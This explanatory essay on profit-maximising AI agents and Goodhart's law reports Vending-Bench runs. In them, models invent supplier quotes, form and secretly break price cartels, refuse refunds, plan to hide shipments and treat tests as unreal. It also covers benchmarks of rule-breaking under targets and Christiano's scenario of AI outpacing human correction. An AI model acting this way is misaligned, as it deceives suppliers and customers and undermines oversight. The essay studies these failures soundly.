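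Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 and earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by Opus 4.8. Its honesty may explain some of the lost income, since Opus 4.7, which invented quotes, talked suppliers down to about half of what Opus 4.8 accepted. But Opus 4.8 also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did and often left its machine mostly empty, and neither problem is related to honesty. It also fixed prices in some runs, and in one it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% after rivals agreed to do the same.

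*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes five Arena runs from June in which Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 started every cartel and finished last. In one run, it planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

Reports on Opus 5 tend to run two results together. Its record average of $11,182 came from running alone. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) gives that figure as the outcome of a competition, but in the Arena Opus 5 lost to GPT-5.6 Sol. (Even the record was narrow. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by $245, and Andon Labs puts a margin of more than $2,000 either side of Opus 5's average.)

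Over six Arena games, Opus 5 broke eleven truces with its rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, after Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi K3, it didn't mention this for a week, while both competitors undercut Kimi K3. Breaking an agreement to keep prices high benefits shoppers at the rival's expense.

Refunds are simpler, because the customer has paid for something faulty and wants the money back. Over the six games, Opus 5 refunded a total of $8.54, according to TechRepublic, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still finished ahead. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could save money and effort by ignoring complaints, since it saw no clear penalty for doing so. In a contest in the spring, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each received hundreds of refund requests. Opus 4.7 paid none of them, while GPT-5.5 paid them all and made more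 money.

The newest results, from September 2026, make it hard to rank companies neatly. GPT-6 Astra has the highest average of any model, at $15,515, and Andon Labs never caught it lying. But GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model from the same company, invented a supplier's quote, kept goods it hadn't been charged for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments from suppliers. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it lied to suppliers and refused refunds.

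### Training for sales, and targets at work

A vending-machine agent gets its objective as an instruction. Developers can also train a model on the objective, which makes it better at whatever raises profit or sales. El and Zou (2025) tried this in *Moloch's Bargain*, using language models that wrote sales pitches for real products. Other language models, playing shoppers with various backgrounds, compared two pitches for a product and chose one. El and Zou then trained the pitch-writing models on the winning pitches, and in some versions on the shoppers' reasons as well.

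Sales rose by 6.3% after training, and deceptive marketing, meaning pitches that misrepresented the product, rose by 14.0%. These are relative increases, so if 100 pitches in 1,000 had been misleading before training, 114 would be misleading afterwards. The models were instructed throughout to stay faithful to the product description. Training rewarded them for pitches that shoppers chose, not for lying, but some of the chosen pitches were false. The shoppers were simulated and the models were small, so the percentages may not carry over to real advertising. But the mechanism requires only that buyers can't check a claim before they buy, and this lack of information can also make the first welfare theorem fail.

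*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 simulated work tasks, each with a performance target that an agent could reach more easily by breaking a safety, legal or ethical rule. In one version of each task, the instructions demanded the result, while in the other the agent was only under pressure to score well, so that any cheating would be on its own initiative.

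The rate of violations ranged from 1.3% for the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, to 71.4% for the worst, and nine of the twelve models fell between 30% and 50%. When the researchers later asked models to judge such actions, the models often classified them as wrong. Claude Opus 4.5's immediate successor organised the four-way cartel, so a good result on one such test is evidently a poor predictor of how the next model will behave, or perhaps of results on a different test.

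In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, warned that trading models might learn that they make more money in periods of market stress, and then act to make such periods more likely. For example, a program that profits from large price swings could learn to sell heavily just when other funds are close to having to sell. The committee raised this as a concern about future systems, and nobody has shown it happening. Testing for it experimentally would be difficult, because a simulated market contains only the kinds of crisis its designers thought of.

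### How much of this comes from the objective?

A profit objective alone doesn't explain why some models lied and colluded. GPT-5.5 had the same instruction as the Claude models, but in the five games with Fable 5 it never accepted an offer to fix prices and finished ahead of Fable 5. The objective gave every model a reason to cheat, but only some did, so the rest of the explanation must lie in how developers trained the models or in the situation they were in.

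GPT-5.5's record is a bit less clean than this suggests. In its first contest, against Opus 4.7, it took part in price cartels, which Andon Labs listed as the one mildly worrying thing about it. A chart from the conference AI Engineer (2026) shows that Opus 4.7 made more money than GPT-5.5 when each model ran alone.

Refusing to join a cartel can also be the selfish choice. Suppose three fishmongers consider charging $6. If all three do, each earns a third of $16, or about $5.33. If two do and the third charges $5.50, she sells 4.5 kilograms and earns $15.75, at least until the others react. Andon Labs says customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so an agent there could stay out of cartels purely to win. GPT-5.5's refusals therefore don't show that it was pursuing anything except profit. Its refunds are better evidence, because if Opus 5 was right that the simulation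 had no clear penalty for ignoring refund requests, a pure profit-maximiser would have kept the money.

None of these agents came close to maximising profit. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI, and the best model makes a quarter of that. Much of the misconduct may have been bad business. A more capable agent might stop telling unprofitable lies, or it might find profitable ones that these models missed. Their behaviour shows what current models try when told to make money, but it is much weaker evidence of what would make the most money.

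An agent could reasonably read "whatever it takes" as permission to act unethically, and an owner who gives that instruction has some responsibility for what follows. But many people would run a simulated vending machine for a prize without lying to anyone. Unlike players of a bluffing game, the suppliers in this simulation had not agreed to be bluffed.

The wording of instructions affects how agents behave. The two GPT-4 instructions led to different prices, and TechRepublic cites a test of AI managers in which a plain instruction not to coerce anyone reduced the worst behaviour in every model. Yet El and Zou's models became more deceptive even when told to be truthful, and agents in the workplace benchmark broke rules when they had only a target to meet. Extreme wording probably makes misconduct more common, but misconduct also occurs without it.

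Some agents also appeared to recognise that they were in a simulation. In one run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers weren't real. That makes it risky to predict from these results what the same model would do in a real shop. But the simulation doesn't fully explain the model's behaviour, because Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to, and that fraud wouldn't have hurt anyone either. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depended on how easily someone could detect an act, not on how much harm it would do. Price-fixing between two sellers leaves less evidence than a false insurance claim.

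Conversely, a model might behave well in a test because it recognises the test. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it reported that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Five days later, Andon Labs published much less flattering results. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs founder Lukas Petersson thinks nobody has established whether models can reliably tell a benchmark from real operations, so it isn't safe to dismiss the bad conduct as play-acting. I think he is right, and the same uncertainty applies to good results.

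With so few runs, some of the differences between models could be luck. Fable 5 formed 9 cartels in 12 runs and Opus 4.8 formed 4 in 12, but a gap at least that large would appear in about one comparison in ten even if the two models were equally prone to collude. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, although its rate of collusive emails was still more than double that of Opus 4.8 after Andon Labs adjusted for this. The change from Opus 5 (six games out of six) to Opus 5.5 (none out of four) is much harder to attribute to chance. But the two models faced different opponents, so the change may partly reflect how willing those opponents were to join a cartel.

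The simulation also left out nearly everything that restrains a real shopkeeper. Agents in the Arena could report unfair behaviour to the management, but every report got the same automatic reply that someone "may or may not" act on it, and nobody ever did. A supplier couldn't phone another supplier to check a quote. Friedman's case for maximising profit assumed that businesses would be bound by law and ethical custom, but the models had only whatever ethical custom they had picked up in training.

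Some runs suggest that enforcement would change some of this behaviour. In one, Opus 4.8 turned down a price-fixing deal because it was "risky and probably against the rules". In another, it considered whether anyone would report the coordination, decided that the rules didn't forbid it, and went ahead. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had turned down collusion, reasoning that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. Fines and inspections could restrain an agent that reasons like Opus 4.8 if it expects to be caught. They would do little to prevent false quotes that no supplier can check, so an owner would still need an agent that reasons more like Sonnet 4.5 to avoid those.

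## Why can a nearly right measure lead to bad outcomes when it is maximised?

Andon Labs told its vending-machine agents to maximise a bank balance, which doesn't record whether they treat suppliers honestly. Most of the time this omission hardly matters, because stocking the drinks people want both raises the balance and pleases customers. It matters once the easy, harmless ways of making money run out. Economists ran into a similar problem in the 1970s, when central banks began setting targets for the amount of money in the economy.

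### Goodhart's law

Central banks had noticed that the money supply and spending tended to rise together, and hoped to control spending and inflation by controlling the money supply. The British economist Charles Goodhart discussed this policy in a paper at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, and remarked that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

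In a later account, which a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart called this a humorous, throwaway line. The oil shock and high inflation of 1973–74 might have weakened many economic relationships anyway, but he was struck that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. This is probably partly because people respond to controls. If a central bank holds down one type of deposit, commercial banks can offer a slightly different account that the target doesn't cover, and customers will spend as much as before.

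*Goodhart's law* now refers generally to the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its intended goal once people target it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the best-known version, by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Strathern's version leaves out Goodhart's qualifier "tend to", and much of the recent theory is about when the tendency holds.

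### Four ways for a measure to fail

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), distinguished four mechanisms, which they called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure partly reflects luck. Say the grocers' AI tries out 100 bakeries for a week each and keeps the one whose bread sold best. If quality and luck each account for half of the variation in sales, and both follow a bell curve, a bakery that sold $200 more than average in its trial week can be expected to sell only $100 more than average in later weeks. The grocers will be disappointed, but they will still have made the best choice they could from the results.

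In *extremal* Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal within the usual range but not outside it. Retailers often judge a shop by its stock turnover (yearly sales divided by stock held). Among ordinary shops, higher turnover usually means fresher food and less waste. An AI told to maximise turnover would keep almost nothing in stock, and shoppers would find empty shelves. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this mechanism as especially worrying, because a system can behave well in one range and very differently in another, often with little or no warning.

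*Causal* Goodhart happens when the measure and the goal rise together only because something else causes both. Good fishmongers tend to have long queues, but an AI that closes a till to lengthen the queue won't improve the fish. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Developers often train these models with a *reward model*, a second AI trained to predict how people will rate an answer. If informative answers are often long, the reward model may learn to favour length, and the language model will then write longer answers that are no better.

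In *adversarial* Goodhart, somebody games the measure on purpose. If a produce exchange ranks farmers by customer ratings, some farmers will buy ratings. The AI can also game a measure itself. Several vending-machine agents invented quotes from rival suppliers, which a supplier may treat as a measure of what a customer could get elsewhere. The 2022 study of reward models warns that its results might not hold for more powerful models, because the ones it tested were not expected to be powerful enough to behave adversarially.

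These mechanisms need different remedies. A longer trial would reduce the role of luck in choosing a bakery, and an experiment with the tills would show that queues don't improve fish. But the AI would learn nothing about a shop with almost no stock from ten more years of ordinary shops' records, and more ratings don't help if farmers are buying them.

### Output and clean air

A planner AI has 100 units of resources to divide between output, x, and clean air, y. People's welfare is

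W = ln x + ln y,

where ln is the natural logarithm. With this formula, the same percentage change always matters equally. Doubling output adds 0.69 to welfare, however much output there was before, and halving the amount of clean air subtracts 0.69. The planner doesn't know the formula. Its builders have told it to maximise x.

| Output, x | Clean air, y | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.38 |
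| 30 | 70 | 7.65 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
| 95 | 5 | 6.16 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Raising output from 20 to 50 makes people better off at every step, so anyone who tested only that range would conclude that output measures welfare very well. Beyond 50, people lose more from dirtier air than they gain from extra output. Beyond 80, they are worse off than they were at 20.

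Welfare then falls without limit. Once x has reached 99, output can rise by only about another 1%, which would add 0.01 to welfare. But the planner can keep halving the remaining clean air, and each halving lowers welfare by 0.69. The planner's own figures don't show this fall, because it scores an increase in x from 80 to 90 the same as an increase from 20 to 30.

### Objectives that leave something out

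*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and want more of each. Resources are limited, and every attribute uses some of them. People can describe only some of the attributes to an AI, so its objective rises with those and does not depend on the rest. The AI then changes the world step by step until its objective is as high as resources allow.

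Suppose the AI has settled on a plan in which an attribute omitted from its objective is above its lowest possible level. The AI could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective. This would increase the objective, so the plan wasn't the best one. If the AI settles on a plan at all, that plan must therefore have every omitted attribute at its minimum. If clean air is omitted, for example, the AI would sacrifice it only because it uses resources that could go to output.

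The minimum might be tolerable, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need a further condition to show that people end up badly off. They require that, for any chosen level of welfare, the set of possible situations at least that good is *compact*, which loosely means that going far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. If this condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the AI will eventually push people below any given level of welfare, however low. If the condition doesn't hold, an AI could pursue some incomplete objective to the end without this happening. One way to satisfy the condition is through diminishing returns, where the benefit of spending another unit of resources on an attribute shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. Output and clean air in the planner's example both have diminishing returns.

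Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, content diversity and community wellbeing, but they put only two of the four in the objective. Whichever two they choose, total value eventually falls below where it started.

Each assumption matters, and markets don't always satisfy them. If a law in the planner's example required at least 30 units of clean air, the planner would stop at x = 70, where welfare is 7.65, and people would be better off than at the start. Whoever writes such a law has to think of clean air first, and could put it in the objective instead. But a minimum is easier to agree on than an exact rate of exchange between output and clean air.

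Diminishing returns may also be weaker than the logarithms imply. If welfare were √x + √y, it would fall from 13.4 at the start to 10 when the clean air was gone, so the loss would be limited. If welfare were x + ½y, maximising output would also maximise welfare. A planner therefore needs to know whether people could do without what its objective omits.

An omitted attribute can help produce what the AI is maximising. If dirty air makes workers ill, output might depend on x × y, where x is now the resources that go into production and y is the resources that go to clean air. Output would then be zero without clean air, and an AI that maximised output would split the resources evenly between the two. People would prefer about two-thirds to go to clean air, since they also value it for its own sake. Competition can protect customers in a similar way, because a grocer who treats them badly loses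 sales.

The theorem also assumes that the AI maximises its objective as far as it can and that nobody changes the objective in the meantime. A planner that stopped at x = 60 would leave people better off than they were at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can also get steady improvement by repeatedly revising the objective to cover whatever currently matters most. This works only if the AI lets them make the revisions, doesn't waste resources, and doesn't change the world faster than they can react.

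None of this shows how closely a real economy resembles the model. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that papers of this type, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, don't directly address which models would be informative about the danger. The model's most realistic assumption may be that the objective is incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that AI objectives, like commercial contracts, leave things out because covering every possibility is impossible or too expensive.

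### Paying people for the part you can measure

Employers faced this problem before AI developers did. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed it in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), which models a worker who divides her effort between several tasks, some of which her employer can measure better than others.

A shop assistant, for example, might spend her day serving customers and checking the dates on food. The till records her sales, but nobody records the checks. On a fixed wage, she is willing to do a normal day's work and divides her time as the owner asks. If the owner starts paying a commission on sales, she loses money for every hour she spends checking dates, so she stops. When the owner needs both tasks done, the best commission may be zero, even though the till measures sales perfectly.

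Holmström and Milgrom give the example of teachers who are paid by their pupils' test scores. These teachers may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. A better arithmetic test wouldn't solve this, because it wouldn't measure them either.

The assistant's hours play the same role as the resources in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The main difference is that a person with a weak incentive, such as a fixed wage, still has habits, some pride in the work and an idea of what the job involves. A pricing program that has learned only from profit has none of these, so reducing its reward to zero would leave it with no basis for choosing one price over another.

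Language models are somewhere in between. They learn a great deal from human writing before developers reward them for results, so developers can try the equivalent of a small commission by rewarding the model for good results and penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour.

### Christiano's slow catastrophe

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that this kind of failure could spread through a whole society. People can pursue some goals, such as raising profit or reducing the number of reported crimes, by trial and error because the results are quick and easy to measure. Other goals, such as helping customers or actually preventing crime, require understanding what is going on. Machine learning improves trial and error much more than it improves understanding, so society gets better at achieving measurable goals and relies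 on them more and more.

Maximising profit works well at first, because the easiest way for a company to increase its profit may be to make something people want. As AI systems use up those opportunities, more of the remaining profit comes from manipulating customers and influencing regulators. Governments respond with new rules and measures, and AI systems learn to get around those too. Eventually people can no longer follow what is happening well enough to correct it. Christiano expected a gradual decline, without a moment when everyone could see that things had gone wrong.

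In Christiano's account, unlike in the theorem, people keep revising the objective. He claims that the revisions fall behind, partly because the AI systems influence the people making them.

In the comments on the post, Christiano said he thought video of the world would still look fine to human raters when things had already gone badly wrong. He wasn't imagining AI systems that openly attack people, which he thought developers could probably train them not to do. His median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, doubted that the slow decline would last long. He argued that if people had AI that was even fairly well aligned, they would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse problems such as the manipulation of social media users for clicks.

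History gives the optimists some support, since companies have pursued profit for centuries while living standards in many countries rose enormously. But those companies had human staff, whose ability to manipulate people was limited, and legislators had decades to respond to each new abuse. When El and Zou trained language models on sales, misleading sales pitches increased, which is consistent with the early part of Christiano's story. Nobody has tested the later part, in which people lose the ability to correct the problem.

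### How the errors are distributed

The theorem and Christiano's argument both suggest that a nearly right measure will eventually fail badly. A more recent group of mathematical results gives a more mixed picture. It begins with the equation

M = G + error,

where G is the true goal and M is the measure. An AI looks at many possible plans and keeps only those with the highest M. The question is what happens to the average G of those plans as the AI gets pickier.

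El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the harm from maximising a nearly right measure depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution has a *light tail* if extreme values are very rare, as with height, where nobody is ten times as tall as average, and a *heavy tail* if they are more common, as with wealth. If the measure's errors have a heavier tail than the plans' true values, the plans with the very highest scores will mostly be the ones with the largest errors.

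Most of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results assume that the error is *independent* of the goal, so good and bad plans are equally likely to get a misleading score. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. The table gives some cases from both papers.

| True goal | Error | As the AI gets pickier, the goal... | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Smaller bell curve, independent or not | keeps rising | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
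| Heavy tail | Lighter tail, independent | keeps rising, and M stays an excellent guide | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Limited range | Light (exponential) tail, independent | rises, then levels off | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Limited range | Heavy tail, independent | rises, then falls back to the average of a random plan | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Light tail | Heavy tail, largest for bad plans | falls to its minimum | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
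| No lower limit | Tail gets heavier as plans get worse | falls without limit | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |

The bell-curve case is reassuring. Let a be the variance of the goal (a measure of how widely it varies), b the variance of the error, and c their covariance, which is positive if the two tend to rise together. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that when the AI keeps only plans scoring above a high threshold m, their average true value is close to

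m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

Suppose the true value of the available plans has a variance of 4 and the measure's error has a variance of 1. If the error is uncorrelated with true value, each extra point on the measure brings 0.8 points of real improvement on average. If their covariance is 1, it brings 0.71. Among the top-scoring plans, the correlation between score and true value falls towards zero, so the measure becomes useless for ranking them, but they are still very good plans. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign".

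A measure with heavy-tailed error can fail even if it looks excellent beforehand. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough rule for how selective an AI can safely be. If a pricing AI's forecasts have a correlation of 0.99 with what the owners really want, it should not narrow its choice to fewer than the top 14% of plans. To choose safely from the top 1%, it would need a correlation of 0.99995.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated 100,000 versions of a recommendation algorithm for a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it shows. The measure was right about the user's original tastes but underestimated the drift. Across all the versions, its correlation with the user's true satisfaction was 0.8. The best version for the user had a satisfaction score of 56,539, but the version the measure ranked highest scored only 986. They say that a simple simulation like this isn't compelling evidence about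 practice. However, AI that sets prices can change shoppers' habits in a similar way, and a test on last year's sales wouldn't reveal the change.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the penalty that developers use to keep a language model close to its original behaviour. If errors in the reward are independent of true value and have light tails, relaxing the penalty can make the results as good as one likes. If the errors have heavy tails, a model can earn an enormous average reward with almost no penalty while being no more useful than before. Such a model behaves normally almost all the time but very occasionally produces something that is mistakenly given a gigantic score. The original model already produced such outputs now and then, so making them slightly more common adds very little to the penalty.

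Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models and found that their scores were mostly consistent with light tails. This is reassuring for those models but may not carry over to markets, because financial returns have heavy tails. Developers could cap a trading AI's reward to remove the extremes, but Kwa and colleagues warn that the AI would then have no reason to take huge gains or losses into account. With a cap of $1 million in each direction, losing $500 million would count the same as losing $1 million.

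Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either. The 2022 study of reward models found that optimising a reward too far made results worse, and Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because the errors depended on quality. Their example, applied to products in a shop, is a measure that scores very good and very bad products perfectly but makes large errors about ordinary ones. However high a score the AI requires, nearly all the products that reach it will be ordinary ones that the measure happened to overrate.

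The clean-air example has the same weakness. If the planner picks x at random between 0 and 100, average welfare is 7.21. If it picks at random from the tenth of splits with the highest output, the average falls to 5.86, and for the top hundredth it falls to 3.60. The error here has only a light tail, but the measure is most wrong where people are worst off, because the planner gets its last units of output by taking the last units of clean air.

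### Can anyone tell when to stop?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can tell in advance how far a general-purpose AI can optimise its objective before outcomes get worse. Developers cannot write down human preferences as a formula, so they cannot calculate the error in their objective or know how heavy its tail is. Training also falls short of the objective they write, because data, model size and computing power are limited. Maier and colleagues consider harmful outcomes a plausible default, since the error can grow in any of the many directions that the objective leaves out. They conclude that developers need to limit optimisation, for example by stopping training early or restricting model capacity.

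The claim about prediction is convincing if it means that nobody can find the breaking point from the objective alone. In the clean-air example, x contains no information about what happens at 50. But people may notice the breaking point as they approach it. When output rises from 20 to 30, welfare rises by 0.27. The next two steps of 10 add 0.13 and 0.04, and the step after that subtracts 0.04. A planner that asked people how they were doing after each step could stop close to the best point without predicting it. This wouldn't work if dirty air took twenty years to make people ill, or if the planner raised output from 20 to 99 in an afternoon.

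The claim that harm is a plausible default is weaker. Not knowing how the errors are distributed doesn't make the worst distribution likely, and Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs cover only specific families of distributions. But most of the reassuring results assume independence, and an objective that omits something people need will violate that assumption in a harmful direction whenever the omitted thing competes for resources. We can therefore partly predict the outcome by asking where the error comes from. A grocer's AI that slightly misjudges tomorrow's demand for bread will probably do little harm, while an AI that runs an economy with no term for pollution in its objective will probably do much more.

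If nobody can locate the breaking point, nobody can be sure that the proposed limit comes before it. Stopping very early would be safer, but it would give up benefits, as when a planner stops at x = 25 although people would be better off at 50.

*Embedded Agency* describes how a limit could avoid this difficulty by starting with a range of actions that people already trust, in the sense that their average error is low. Suppose the grocers have records of 1,000 pricing plans that human managers have used. The plans caused an average of $5 a day in harm that profit doesn't measure, and no plan's unmeasured harm was below zero. If the AI picks a plan at random from the 100 most profitable, the expected harm can't exceed $50 a day, even if those 100 plans caused all the harm. If it always picks the single most profitable plan, the harm could be as high as $5,000 a day. Picking at random gives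 up some profit, but it lets the grocers limit the expected harm without knowing which plans are harmful or why.

The guarantee holds only if the old plans are as safe now as they were when people used them. When one shop in the region doubled the price of bottled water during a flood, its customers could walk to the next shop. If an AI in every shop picks that plan at the same time, customers will have no cheaper shop to go to, and the harm could be greater than anything in the records.

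## Should the AI maximise the total surplus from trade?

An AI that clears a market for buyers and sellers needs an objective that counts the gains to both. Economists usually propose *total surplus*, which is buyers' willingness to pay minus sellers' costs, summed over all trades. An AI with this objective would not hold back trout to keep the price up, as the town's single fishmonger did. But total surplus counts a dollar as equally valuable to everybody, so it doesn't depend on who ends up with the money.

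### Adding up bids and offers

Suppose four buyers each want to buy one megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity for a given hour, and four power stations each want to sell one. The software ranks the bids from highest to lowest and the offers from lowest to highest, then compares them in pairs.

| Bid | Offer | Surplus if they trade |
|---|---|---|
| €120 | €10 (wind) | €110 |
| €90 | €30 (hydro) | €60 |
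| €70 | €60 (gas) | €10 |
| €40 | €100 (oil) | −€60 |

The first three trades produce a total surplus of €180. The fourth would cost the seller more than it is worth to the buyer, so the software rejects it. Any price between €60 and €70 suits everyone who trades. At €65, buyers gain €85 and sellers gain €95. At €60, buyers gain €100 and sellers gain €80. The total is €180 either way, because every euro a buyer pays goes to a seller.

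The software calculates the surplus only from the bids and offers, which may be false. If the owner of the gas power station also owns the wind farm, she can offer the gas station's electricity at €69 instead of its true cost of €60, and she will earn more from both. The sum also leaves out the harm from the gas station's smoke, unless the owner has to pay for it and includes that cost in her offer.

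### Europe's daily electricity auction

A program called Euphemia has used this objective in Europe since 2014 to work out who will generate and who will buy electricity the next day. It is a conventional optimisation program that doesn't learn from data, but it does the job a market-clearing AI would do. In 2025 it covered 27 countries and handled an average of 5.21 million MWh a day, according to the NEMO Committee's *CACM Annual Report 2025*, which comes from the exchanges that run the market.

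Under European law, the algorithm must aim to maximise economic surplus, set a single price for each zone and period, and respect the limits of the network (European Commission, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2015/1222*, 2015). The *EUPHEMIA Public Description* (2020) by PCR PXs, the power exchanges that developed the algorithm, called this surplus "social welfare". PCR PXs' *EUPHEMIA Public Description* (2024) calls it "economic surplus", which is more accurate.

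Buyers and sellers send in their orders by noon. Some orders are simple, like those in the table. Others are *block orders*, which cover several hours. The algorithm often has to accept a block order whole or not at all, because a power station may not be able to run for just one hour. A seller can also set a minimum income for a station for the day, so that it doesn't start up at a loss. Network operators report the capacity of the power lines, the energy lost in them, and limits on how fast flows can change.

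The algorithm returns a price for each zone and period, the amounts bought and sold, the flows between zones, and a list of the block orders it accepted. Prices differ between zones when the lines between them are full. If electricity costs €20 per MWh in the north and €70 in the south, and the line can carry only 100 MWh, southern buyers pay €5,000 more for that electricity than northern sellers receive. This *congestion rent* counts towards total surplus, along with the gains of buyers and sellers.

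Block orders make the calculation hard. The algorithm first assumes that it can accept any fraction of a block, which gives an upper limit on the surplus. It then picks a block that it had partly accepted, solves the problem with the whole block and again without it, and repeats this with other blocks. For each promising selection, it checks whether any set of prices would suit everyone in it. In one of PCR PXs' worked examples, the upper limit is 3,500, and a selection worth 3,050 passes the check. Another selection is worth 3,440, but no valid prices exist for it, so the algorithm discards it. The algorithm therefore gives up some surplus so that no block's owner has to trade at a loss.

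Other rules also override the objective. When the price in a zone is negative, producers pay to get rid of electricity, so wasting it increases the surplus. The algorithm could waste it by scheduling power in both directions between two zones at once, since some energy is lost each way. A real line can carry power in only one direction at a time, so the designers added a rule to prevent this.

The rule for shortages is more revealing, because it doesn't rely only on maximising surplus. Maximising surplus can leave one zone with much deeper power cuts than its neighbours, because supplying it would use more of the network's scarce capacity. Where this could happen, the algorithm subtracts a large penalty from the surplus, based on how much demand goes unmet in the worst-affected zone. PCR PXs acknowledge that this deals with shortages outside the framework of maximising surplus. Zones that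 have agreed to share shortages also get more equal cuts when this doesn't change the total surplus.

The total surplus also doesn't measure how much good the market does. It averaged about €11.8 billion a day in 2025, according to the NEMO Committee, or roughly €2,300 per MWh, yet average prices in most countries were only €60 to €120 per MWh. Much of the difference probably comes from buyers who want electricity at any price and therefore bid the highest price the market allows. If half of the power went to such buyers, raising the maximum bid by €1,000 per MWh would add about €2.6 billion a day to the recorded surplus, even if every household used as much electricity as before. The total is still useful for choosing between sets of trades on the same day.

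### One unit of power and two households

Suppose one unit of power is left, and two households want it. The first has an income of $200,000 and bids $400. The second has an income of $20,000 and bids $200. Supplying either household costs the same, so an AI that maximises total surplus gives the unit to the first.

Now suppose the worth of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, so a dollar matters ten times as much to the second household as to the first. On this scale, the first household would gain 400/200,000 = 0.002 from the power and the second would gain 200/20,000 = 0.01, which is five times as much. The first household would gain more than the second only if its bid were above $2,000.

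Nobody can observe these gains directly, and some economists deny that anyone can compare them between people. But an AI that chooses between the households by adding up dollars still makes such a comparison, because it treats a dollar as worth the same to both. Most people would find it more plausible that a dollar is worth more to one household than to the other.

Bids still contain useful information. If two households have the same income and one bids twice as much, the higher bidder probably needs the power more. A bakery's bid also reflects what customers will pay for its bread, which a planner would struggle to find out otherwise. Rich and poor households seldom bid against each other in Europe's auction, because electricity suppliers buy in bulk for all their customers. Households would compete with each other more often if each had an AI that bid on its behalf.

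The first household could take the power and pay the second $300, which both would prefer to the second household getting the power. The first would get power it values at $400 for $300, and the second would have $300 instead of power it values at $200. On the scale above, the second household would gain 0.015 instead of 0.01.

This is a good argument for total surplus, since a larger surplus leaves more to share out, but it depends on the second household receiving the $300. In an ordinary auction, the first household pays the power company, and the second household gets neither the power nor the money.

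### Could the winners compensate the losers?

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed tests that don't require anyone to pay compensation. Under the *Kaldor-Hicks test*, as economists now usually state it, a change is an improvement if the winners *could* compensate the losers and still be better off. Giving the last unit of power to the first household passes this test because that household could afford to pay the second $300. Kaldor wanted economists to be able to recommend policies such as free trade in grain without comparing one person's wellbeing with another's. Politicians could decide separately whether to compensate the landowners who lost money.

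Hicks later argued that if a country applied the test consistently, almost everyone would probably be better off in the long run, because people who lost from one decision would gain from others. That is reasonable if gains and losses fall roughly at random. It is less convincing for an AI that allocates goods by bids, because the household with $20,000 will be outbid for most scarce goods week after week.

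The economist Tibor Scitovsky found a different problem in 1941. Suppose under policy A, Ann has two loaves and Bob has one trout. Under policy B, Ann has one loaf and Bob has two trout. Each would most like one loaf and one trout. Failing that, Ann prefers two loaves to one, and Bob prefers two trout to one.

A switch from A to B hurts Ann and helps Bob, but Bob could then more than make up for her loss without being worse off than he was under A. If he gave her one of his two trout, she would have a loaf and a trout, which she prefers to two loaves, and he would still have one trout, as he did under A.

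Now suppose policy B is in place and someone proposes returning to A. Ann would gain a loaf, which she could give to Bob. He would then have a loaf and a trout, which he prefers to two trout, and she would still have one loaf. The switch back therefore passes too, so a planner AI could alternate between the two policies forever and record an improvement every time.

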